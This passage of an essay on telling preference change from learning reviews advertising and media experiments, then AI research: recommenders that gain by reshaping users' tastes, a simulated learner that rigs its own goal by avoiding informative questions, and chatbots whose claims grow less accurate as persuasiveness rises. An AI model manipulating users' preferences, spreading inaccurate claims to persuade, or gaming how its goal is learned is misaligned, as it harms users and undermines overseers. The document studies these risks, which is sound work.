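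Becker and Murphy (1993) proposed the complementary account in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*. They think that Nora's tastes are the same as before and that she may have learned nothing, but that the water and the advertisement go together, as strawberries go with cream. She enjoys the water more when she has the rower in mind. If her utility is $u(x,A,y)$, where $x$ is the amount of water, $A$ is the advertising she has seen and $y$ is everything else she consumes, the advertisement is a complement to the water when

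$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x\,\partial A}>0$$

More advertising therefore raises the value to Nora of one more bottle, say from £1.20 to £1.80. The function $u$ stays the same, so Becker is again explaining what most people would call a change of taste without assuming that tastes change, as he and Stigler did with music. Nora need not enjoy the advertisement for this to happen. Becker and Murphy allow that people may dislike watching advertisements, which would explain why broadcasters offer them programmes in return.

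If advertising only informs, it should have little effect on people who already know the product, and a plain statement of the facts should work as well as a film of a rower. If it persuades, it should also affect regular drinkers, and the new taste could outlast the campaign. If it is a complement to the drink, regular drinkers should respond too, but the extra enjoyment should fade once they forget the rower. These last two views are hard to tell apart because people can remember an advertisement for decades, so a defender of fixed tastes can always say that Nora still remembers the rower.

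The informative account is easier to test against the other two. In *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, Ackerberg (2001) compared American households' purchases of a new yoghurt with the television advertisements they had seen for it. The advertisements made households that had never bought the yoghurt more likely to try it, but had little effect on those that had bought it before. This favours the informative account, at least for new products. The result is also consistent with discovery, since people who try a yoghurt because of an advertisement may find out that they like it, much as Ben's friend did with raw fish.

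Other advertising seems to work without informing anyone. In *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues (2010) varied the letters that a South African lender sent to more than 50,000 past customers. Adding a photograph of an attractive woman increased demand for loans by about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. The photograph contained no information about the loan. But it may only have led more customers to read the letter, and they may then have borrowed because of the loan's terms. The result is therefore evidence against a purely informative account of advertising, but it does not show that the photograph changed anyone's preference for borrowing.

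### Galbraith and Hayek

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that firms in rich countries create many of the wants they satisfy, through advertising and people's wish to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect. He thought that a want can't justify making a product if the firm had to create that want first, and that the same resources might do more good in schools or parks.

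Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that, apart from basic needs such as food and shelter, people want things because they see others enjoying them. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had ever written one, but it doesn't follow that literature is unimportant. Hayek added that each producer is only one of many influences on people and cannot determine what they want.

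Hayek is right that a want can matter even if it came from outside. But novelists and the restaurant owner who drugged Hugo both gave people new tastes, and we can judge them differently. Galbraith's argument depends on the persuasive account, which holds that advertising changes what people want. If Nora only learned from the advertisement that the water was low in salt, it helped her satisfy a want she already had.

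If the advertisement did change her taste, it is unclear whether she gained by buying the bottle. She paid £1.50 for something worth £1.20 to her by her old taste and £1.80 by her new one, so she lost 30p by the first standard and gained 30p by the second. The economists Dixit and Norman assessed advertising by both standards in 1978 and concluded that firms would tend to advertise too much by either. Becker and Murphy avoided choosing between the standards by assuming that tastes stay fixed.

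### Television in India and Brazil

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied the arrival of cable television in rural India. They used annual surveys of women in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable reached 21 of the villages during that time, so they could compare changes there with changes in villages that already had cable or still lacked it. After cable arrived, women named fewer situations in which it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and reported more say in household decisions. Fertility also fell. Jensen and Oster estimated that, within two years, cable closed 45% to 70% of the gap between rural and urban areas in these attitudes and behaviours.

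Cable companies did not choose villages at random, but before cable arrived, attitudes in the chosen villages had not been changing faster than elsewhere. Television therefore probably caused the later change in attitudes. It is less clear what kind of change it was. Popular programmes showed city women who had jobs, married later and had fewer children. A mother who wanted a son to support her in old age might have concluded from them that a daughter could earn money too. Her preference for a boy would then have been derived from her wish for support, and it would have weakened because her beliefs changed.

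Women who had said that beatings were acceptable may also have adapted their wishes to what they could expect, as Sen feared people in lasting poverty would. Seeing that other women lived differently could have revived a wish they had given up. Or they may have learned which answers educated interviewers approve of. The fall in fertility suggests that this last explanation is at least incomplete, since a desire to please interviewers would not lead women to have fewer children.

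*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) reports a similar effect in Brazil. The television network Globo reached different parts of the country at different times from the 1960s onwards. Its soap operas, or novelas, showed much smaller families than most Brazilians had. In the novelas examined, 72% of the main female characters under 50 had no children and another 21% had only one. Using census records from 1970 to 1991, La Ferrara and colleagues estimated that women living in areas that received Globo were about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was largest among poorer women and those in the middle and later years of childbearing, which suggests that many women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

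Globo could have affected births just by giving couples something else to do in the evening. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore looked at the names parents gave their children. In areas that received Globo, there was about a 33% chance that the twenty most popular names included that of a main character from a current novela, compared with about 8.5% elsewhere. So parents were paying attention to the characters.

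A novela can make a small family look possible or respectable, and a woman who already wanted fewer children might then feel able to tell her husband. It can also make a small family look glamorous to a woman who had wanted six children. The birth records fit both descriptions. The children's names are more puzzling, because a character's name is hardly evidence about the world. Parents may have heard a new name and found that they liked it, or they may have liked it because it reminded them of the programme, as the rower added to Nora's enjoyment of the water. Neither explanation requires a change in fundamental preferences, though the data do not rule one out.

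### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Researchers can learn more about how a broadcast changes people's minds if they ask viewers about particular facts. In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, an American channel that favours the Republicans. They offered a randomly chosen group $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of CNN, a rival channel, instead of Fox (*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025).

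At the end of the month, the people paid to watch CNN were about 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that COVID-19 can have lasting effects, and 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled it better. They were 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, and about 10 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot. They were also more likely to think that Fox would not report wrongdoing by Donald Trump, then president.

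Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to partisan coverage filtering, in which channels choose which facts to report. Viewers who switched had heard about things Fox had hardly covered. The experiment is therefore the clearest case so far of media influencing people through their beliefs. If someone wants people to be able to vote safely in an election, and comes to think the virus is more dangerous than they had supposed, their support for postal voting should rise without any change in what they basically want.

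Two months later, most people had gone back to Fox and most of the differences had faded. This would fit if CNN had informed viewers, since Fox was again giving them its own selection of facts. But it would also fit if CNN had changed how viewers felt only while they watched it, as Mr. B. loved Johnny Cash only while his stimulator was on.

### What a week or a summer of a different feed does

A social media platform can influence its users just by choosing which of other people's posts they see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) install a browser extension that reordered their feeds in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, opposition to cooperation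 between the parties and support for undemocratic practices, and marked the post as hostile if it had at least four.

Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments, each lasting a week. In one, some participants saw about 91% fewer hostile posts than a control group, and in the other, some saw about 23% more. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees, before the experiment and on the day after it ended. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers note that American partisans have taken about three years to cool by that much. The margins of error are wide, and each estimate could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large.

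Short surveys inside the feed also asked people about their emotions. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness about 4 points lower, and those who saw more reported similar increases. In the survey after the experiment, emotions did not differ detectably. That survey asked a different question, about how often people had felt each emotion on social media, and may have been less sensitive, so the result does not establish that the anger passed while the coldness remained.

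Information explains this experiment's result less easily than it explains the result with Fox viewers. A post that insults Republicans may report something they did or only express contempt for them. If people became colder because they learned about bad behaviour, their feelings depended on a belief. If they picked up the writer's contempt, the post changed their feelings without giving them a reason. Piccardi and colleagues did not separate these explanations or test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

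Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of the platform's own selection of posts. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed.

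The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. It also contained more conservative posts. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's answers more conservative on several questions, but not all.

| | Effect of switching the algorithm on |
|---|---|
| Putting Republican issues first, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 percentage points |
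| Calling the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points |
| Party allegiance and feelings towards the two parties | no detectable change |

The feed may have changed derived preferences and left more basic loyalties alone. Someone who sees more posts about crime may come to think crime is more common and give it higher priority, while caring about safety as much as before. But party allegiance is not necessarily a fundamental preference, and it may change more slowly than opinions about the news. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings towards the other party, using posts selected for hostility.

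For users who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off for seven weeks made no detectable difference to any of these attitudes. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had also found that switching the algorithm off had no political effect, and many people concluded that feed algorithms don't influence politics. Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that users who leave the algorithm go on seeing posts from the accounts they found through it. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative accounts (11.7% followed at least one, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed).

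An influence can therefore last without any change in taste, because users' surroundings have changed and they keep encountering the same kind of reasons. The algorithm may also have shown people new accounts to follow that they would have liked all along. Or following an account may itself have made people like it more, as some experiments on choice suggest.

Switching the algorithm on and switching it off may also have had different effects because people had chosen their original feeds, and those who had picked the chronological one might react differently to what they see. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and similar characteristics did not explain the difference, but they could not rule out differences in personality. They did not survey people again after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the conservative shift lasted.

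### Conversations with AI systems

Unlike a feed or a soap opera, a chatbot can answer objections. It also leaves a written record, so researchers can count and check its factual claims. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They asked participants before and after the conversation how far they agreed with a position on that issue. They then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims using another AI system, whose ratings they had compared with those of professional fact-checkers.

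The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies. When they told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, people's agreement rose 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than in a control group. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, the difference was 10.6 points. The plain instruction worked better than moral reframing, which appeals to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which draws on the listener's own experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

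Moral reframing did poorly, which suggests that persuasion doesn't mainly help people see what they already care about, though the models may just have been bad at reframing. But other comparisons also suggest that persuasion works through information. Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points.

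Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When they told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions by about 16 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

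The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was not significantly more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In a later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They paid the debaters to research the issues and let them choose which ones to argue. Over text, the debaters changed people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems changed them by 4.6 points more.

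The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The restricted system was no more persuasive than debaters who had since received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People's sense of whether their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

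The restriction changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims, so it doesn't prove that the claims were what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues also cannot say why claims would persuade. Each claim might persuade people a little, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument a given listener cares about, or people might take its length as a sign that the case is strong.

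All three explanations involve beliefs. Suppose Oscar comes to support public ownership of the railways after a chatbot gives him 37 arguments for it. He may now believe that fares would fall, or only that a position with so many arguments for it is probably right. Either way, his new preference is derived from a belief, and he may want cheap and reliable trains just as much as before. If the claim about fares was false, the chatbot misled him without changing his tastes.

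The effects faded considerably. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from the experiments with debaters and other persuaders, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered again, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People may have forgotten the facts and lost the preferences that rested on them, or they may have heard the other side since. These effects are far weaker than the one Armstrong describes, in which a ten-minute conversation rewrites a person's goals.

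One experiment in the 2026 series measured behaviour instead of political opinions. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking by text with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI system by about 21p, compared with a conversation about something else.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI system to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Someone who already wanted to help children could give more after learning how much a small sum would do. But people also rated the AI system as more empathetic than the fundraisers, so the facts may not have been the only thing that influenced them. When they had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

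### When a recommender profits from changing tastes

People have designed some chatbots to persuade, but a system that recommends videos can change what its users want even if its designers meant it only to please them. Such a system learns from what people watch, which is good evidence of their tastes only if the recommendations don't change those tastes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem mathematically. In their model, a person is in some mental state $\theta_t$ at each step $t$, and the system takes an action $a_t$, such as showing a video. The person's evaluation of that action is the reward $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$, which depends on their state at the time. The action can also change the state they will be in at the next step. Leaving out the rest of the person's surroundings, a system that tries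 to satisfy people as they are at each moment maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it takes into account.

In the example, the system can show Bob videos about conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. Suppose the system could instead show him cookery videos, which he already likes and which score 20 each. The table gives the total score for each policy.

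| Number of videos | Cookery videos only | Conspiracy videos only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −100 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 800 |

Serving Bob's existing taste works better for the system over two videos, but from the third video onwards it does better by changing his taste. It could learn to do this without any concept of Bob's tastes, by finding through trial and error that some sequences of videos lead to higher totals. But judged by the preferences Bob started with, ten conspiracy videos are worth −1,000.

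The example shows that a system could have an incentive to change people, not that any platform has done so. A system that looked only two videos ahead would not change Bob's preferences. But Carroll and colleagues point out that looking ahead less can also make things worse. Misleading headlines get clicks now but lose the user's trust later, and a short-sighted system would count only the clicks.

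A different story with the same scores can make the influence seem welcome. If the videos were about opera, and Bob hated the first and then loved the rest, most people would be glad that the system had persisted. He might have had a taste for opera that he had not discovered, but the scores would be the same if the system had created that taste.

The model does not separate tastes from beliefs either, because the state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how a person evaluates things. Bob may now watch conspiracy videos because he enjoys them, or because he has come to believe that a secret group runs the country and wants to know what it is planning. In the second case, he might stop watching if someone convinced him that the group did not exist.

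Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's evaluations a system should try to satisfy, and found a fault in each. If only initial preferences count, the system will leave a user's preferences alone, but it will also keep a user a conspiracy theorist if he started as one. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

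If Bob's final preferences count instead, the system is free to change him into someone who approves of what it did. It could use the preferences he would have developed without it, but then helping him develop better ones would not count as a success. The most cautious rule allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of Bob that could arise. In the original example, where the only choice is whether to show him conspiracy videos, this rule requires doing nothing, even if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist who wants them.

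### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that we shouldn't expect AI systems to leave people's preferences alone, any more than we expect this of teachers or friends. They propose that a system should try to improve people's wellbeing within limits, which they call meta-preferences, on how it may change them. Some of these limits resemble a kind of preference that Franklin and colleagues discuss, about how one's own preferences change.

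Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they represent beliefs and preferences separately, so their model can distinguish a Bob who has acquired a false belief from a Bob who has acquired a taste. They propose five limits:

- The system should not set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- The person should not reject what happened when they look back on it.
- The system should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
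- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The limit on accuracy would count against a chatbot that persuaded Oscar with a false claim about fares. Because it concerns what a person ends up believing, not just whether each statement is true, it might also count against the man who told his sister only about burglaries in Glasgow. It would not apply to a system that gave someone a new taste without misleading them.

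Kanwal and Tran state the limit on influence as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences alone, $\pi$ is the system's policy, and $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy, such as interfering as little as possible. The distance $d$ measures how far apart the person's expected preferences at time $t$ would be under the two policies, and $B$ is the maximum total influence allowed.

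Suppose that Bob's rating of conspiracy videos would have stayed at −100 under the baseline, but the system moves it to +100. He is then 200 away from the baseline at every later step, so the sum of the distances keeps growing even if nothing more happens to him. With a budget of 500, the system would break the limit after three steps. A small but lasting change, such as a mild liking for opera, would also use up any budget eventually. Kanwal and Tran add a cap on the distance at each step. They intend it to limit how fast a person changes, but it only limits how far the person can move from the baseline.

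The test of looking back has the same weakness as Christman's. Kanwal and Tran apply it to the preferences a person ends up with, and by then Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of how he became one, so the other limits would have to protect him.

They present the proposal as a sketch and have not tested it on a working system. They leave open how to measure preferences, how large each limit should be and which baseline to use. They also acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have been without the system is a poor standard for someone who was already addicted or prejudiced, since a system might do more good by changing that person.

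A more immediate difficulty is that the system would have to work out Bob's beliefs and preferences from what he clicks, writes and watches. If he watches a conspiracy video to the end, he may believe it, enjoy it or be looking for mistakes in it.

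## How can the two be told apart in a single case?

Recording more of Bob's viewing would not settle whether he believes the conspiracy videos or merely enjoys them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation is compatible with any preferences, unless we assume something about how that person makes mistakes.

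### Many minds behind the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour $\pi$:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from it.

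Suppose a man orders fish whenever he can. He may like fish and be good at getting what he likes, he may hate fish and always pick what he hates, or he may want nothing and order fish out of routine. All three explanations predict every order he will place, so watching him for longer can't show which one is true.

Scientists often prefer the simplest such account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits the man's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and "he wants to do exactly what he does" contains hardly anything else. A sensible account, on which he likes fish but orders too much when he is hungry, needs extra information about which of his orders are mistakes. Simplicity therefore favours the silly account. Simplicity also can't rule out that he wants the exact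 opposite of what we think and makes the opposite mistakes, since that account is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove most of this for any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the silly one.

The same difficulty arises when someone's behaviour changes. Hugo avoided raw fish until the restaurant owner drugged him, and then he sought it out. The drug may have changed what he wanted, in which case he acted rationally throughout, or it may have made him act against an unchanged wish to avoid raw fish. In a similar example, Armstrong and Mindermann favour the second kind of explanation because they think the person's real preferences are very unlikely to include whatever a manipulator happened to choose. That is an assumption, and it would give the wrong answer about Clara, whose illness did change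 her taste.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that they did not get these assumptions from observing behaviour alone.

Evidence about how a person decides can also help. In another of their examples, a poker player with a strong hand will win unless her opponent holds one particular pair, and he has been betting as if he does. She stays in. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he isn't bluffing. If we knew whether she was counting cards or studying his face, we could tell what she wanted. But we would still have to know which of her thoughts were about cards, just as someone who scanned Ben's brain during his first bite would have to know which activity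 meant he liked it.

### Changes of mind and changes of answer

People also answer the same question differently for no lasting reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate such noise from real changes of mind. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, people chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

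On average, these people changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often for harder decisions. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each feature of a patient. Models from sessions further apart tended to be less similar, though the correlation was only −0.12.

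The researchers then divided people into four groups by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median. Those with stable answers came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped considering the rest. Other people gave the features quite different weights from one session to the next, perhaps because they considered each case afresh or because they answered carelessly. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone changed.

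Their four groups may also be less distinct than they seem. Someone who answers erratically will produce a different model in each session even if their values never change, and people with unstable answers did tend to have unstable models. Comparing repeated questions within a session with repeats across sessions would be more informative. If a participant reverses her answer as often within one sitting as over several days, she is probably undecided or not paying attention. If she is consistent within every session but gives a new answer from the third session onwards, she has probably changed her mind. Even then, her answers wouldn't show whether she had discovered what she valued or come to value something new.

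### Which way do you expect to move?

Ben had some evidence the waiter lacked, because he knew what he expected to happen to his own opinion. Someone who is only learning about a fixed taste cannot expect their estimate of it to rise or fall on average.

To see why, let $V$ be the value of raw fish to Ben, which he does not know, and let $e$ be any evidence he might get. After seeing $e$, his estimate is the sum of each possible value $v$ times its new probability $P(v\mid e)$. Before he sees anything, the average of these future estimates is

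$$\sum_e P(e)\sum_v v\,P(v\mid e)=\sum_v v\,P(v)$$

The two sides are equal because adding up $P(e)P(v\mid e)$ over all the possible evidence gives $P(v)$. The right-hand side is Ben's present estimate.

Before tasting, Ben's estimate was −0.5. If one bite will settle the matter, his estimate has a 0.3 chance of rising to +10 and a 0.7 chance of falling to −5, so its average is still 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5. An inconclusive bite might be one he would enjoy with probability 0.9 if he has the taste and 0.2 if he doesn't. He would then have a 0.41 chance of enjoying it, which would raise his estimate to about +4.9, and a 0.59 chance of not enjoying it, which would lower his estimate to about −4.2. He can predict that his estimate will probably fall, but the less likely rise would be larger, so the average is again −0.5.

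Suppose a clinic offers Ben a drug. He knows that nine in ten people who take it end up valuing raw fish at +10, and the rest at −5. The expected later value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. If the drug only helps people notice a taste they already have, then nine in ten of them had that taste before taking it, and Ben should raise his own estimate to 8.5 before he takes it too. If he still puts the value at −0.5, either his probabilities don't match the evidence or he expects the drug to change him.

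We can even apply these figures to Ben individually. If only three in ten people like him have the taste beforehand, the drug must give it to at least six in ten. So at most three of every nine people who end up loving raw fish discovered a taste they already had. If Ben takes the drug and comes to love raw fish, the probability that the drug gave him the taste is at least two-thirds.

This conclusion depends on the figure of three in ten. The clinic might get that figure by letting people taste raw fish without the drug. But if those people had blocked noses that the drug would clear, the clinic would undercount the people who already had the taste.

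Miscalibration can also make opinions change predictably when tastes stay the same. If a man always expects to dislike new food and is usually wrong, his opinion of a new food will tend to rise when he tries it. Ben's sister may also be able to predict that he will come to like raw fish, because she knows him better than he knows himself. The equation therefore applies only if we use one person's probabilities throughout and that person has already accounted for everything they know.

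Selective sampling is a separate problem. Perhaps the clinic recruits in sushi bars, and nine in ten of its customers loved raw fish before they took the drug. Ben, who has never been to a sushi bar, could then reasonably keep his estimate at −0.5 without expecting the drug to have any effect. People's choices about what to try can also bias their own estimates. Delaney and colleagues' shoppers, for example, became too pessimistic about fruit they hadn't tried, although its value never changed.

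### Learning that someone can rig

A process can satisfy the equation and still change people's tastes. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility for AI systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. They call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can shift the goal it expects to end up with, and uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't affect.

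In their example, a child asks one of her parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will do what that parent says. She would find it easier to succeed as a banker. If her parents are sure to agree, but she doesn't know on which career, she finds out something that was already true whichever parent she asks. But if she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", she can choose her career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable and she isn't really learning anything.

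Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. She then expects a 50% chance of each career whichever parent she asks, so the process is unriggable. But the parents would disagree half the time, and her career would then depend on which one she asked, so the process is not uninfluenceable.

Suppose a drug gave three in ten people a liking for raw fish and seven in ten a dislike, at random. Ben's expected value would be −0.5 before and after, just as if he were learning. But if three in ten people liked raw fish beforehand, 21 in every 100 would lose their liking for it and another 21 would gain one. So an expected shift is evidence of preference change if we can rule out miscalibration and selective sampling, but the absence of a shift is not evidence of learning.

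Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, if we allow a rich enough set of possible worlds, any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one. A random change in preferences can therefore look like the discovery of a suitably complicated hidden fact, which a defender of fixed tastes might welcome. Dietrich and List's objection to describing every change as a discovery would apply here too.

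A learner who can influence the result may also avoid learning. In one simulation, both parents were certain to say "doctor", but the system counted itself as undecided until it had asked one of them. It never asked, and went straight for the banker's money. Similarly, a man who suspects he would love living in the country might refuse to spend a weekend there because he doesn't want to give up his job in town.

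Armstrong and colleagues suggest making the goal depend on what would have happened without the learner's influence. They compare this to telling a system to pursue whatever somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still write its own message, but it would learn nothing about its goal from that message. For Ben, we would want to know whether he would have liked raw fish if he had tasted it without the drug. Once he has taken the drug, nobody can observe that directly.

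### Stopping the cause and finding out about it

Switching off Mr. B.'s stimulator couldn't show whether it had created or revealed his love of Johnny Cash. We can sometimes learn more by both removing the cause of a new preference and telling the person what it was.

Suppose a café blows the smell of baking through a vent, and a customer comes to love its bread. If the café turns off the vent and he loses interest, the smell was sustaining his preference. Suppose instead that the café leaves the vent on but tells him about it and admits that the bread comes from a factory. If he loses interest now, his preference probably rested on a belief that the bread was fresh. If he still loves the bread in both cases, he probably has a taste for it, but he could have had it before he first walked in or acquired it there.

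Learning the cause can also change a person in other ways. The customer might stop liking the bread because he is annoyed that the café tricked him, rather than because he had cared whether it was fresh. Checking whether he would buy the same loaf from another shop would help distinguish the two reasons.

Another test is whether we could have predicted the new taste from what the person already liked. If Ben's sister wrote down before his first bite that he would love raw fish, because he loves oysters and smoked salmon, and she was right, that would be some evidence that he discovered the taste. The prediction has to come first because it is easy to find early signs of almost anything in someone's past. Even a correct prediction can't rule out a change, since a drug such as a dopamine agonist might greatly strengthen an existing interest. An incorrect prediction proves even less, because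 people's tastes often don't follow a neat pattern, and plenty of people who love black coffee can't stand olives.

### Asking the person before and after

We could also ask whether people approve of a new preference, both before and after they acquire it. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that make both answers hard to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that these experiences teach a person what something is like, which nobody could know without having the experience, and also change the person's core preferences or goals.

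Tasting a durian, a fruit with a notorious smell, teaches a person what they prefer without changing their preferences. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone can't learn from descriptions what durian tastes like or how much they will value it. Falling in love can both teach a person what they prefer and change it. Beforehand, they don't know what they would be approving of, and afterwards the experience may have produced their approval. It may also have corrected some of their beliefs about their tastes and changed other tastes, without their being able to tell which it did in each case.

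A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person would later be glad of it, after thinking clearly and with all the relevant information. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that this test may not give a definite answer for transformative experiences, since people might be happy whichever way they chose.

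Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers also asking people beforehand. He imagines someone who slightly prefers becoming a parent to remaining child-free and would still prefer it after adopting a child. But parenthood would make him value both lives much less.

| | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Later, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |
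| Later, if he does not | 120 | 128 |

He would approve of adopting both before and after, yet it seems better for him to remain child-free and mildly regret it.

Pettigrew's solution comes from *Choosing for Changing Selves*, in which he treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The person should choose by a weighted average of what these selves value. If the present self has a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4, adopting is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, and staying child-free is worth 120. The man should therefore not adopt, and the government should not nudge him to.

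In Pettigrew's other example, someone now values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, adopting is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, so a government could legitimately nudge him to adopt. The same holds if he gives his future self any weight above one-thirtieth. With these numbers, Pettigrew's test allows a government to push people into a life they don't want and rely on that life to change their minds. He had used a similar case to show that Thaler and Sunstein's test is too permissive because it allows this.

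The averages also assume that 128 for the later self and 12 for the earlier one are on the same scale. Voorhoeve (2006), in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that changes in people's preferences about their own preferences undermine attempts to measure welfare by how far people get what they want. He imagines a struggling artist who would become a successful banker if his values changed. Scores run from 0, for the worst possible combination of life and preferences, to 1, for the best. The artist now rates his own life at 0.8 and life as a contented banker at 0.3, but he would rate the banker's life at 1 by the values he would have as a banker.

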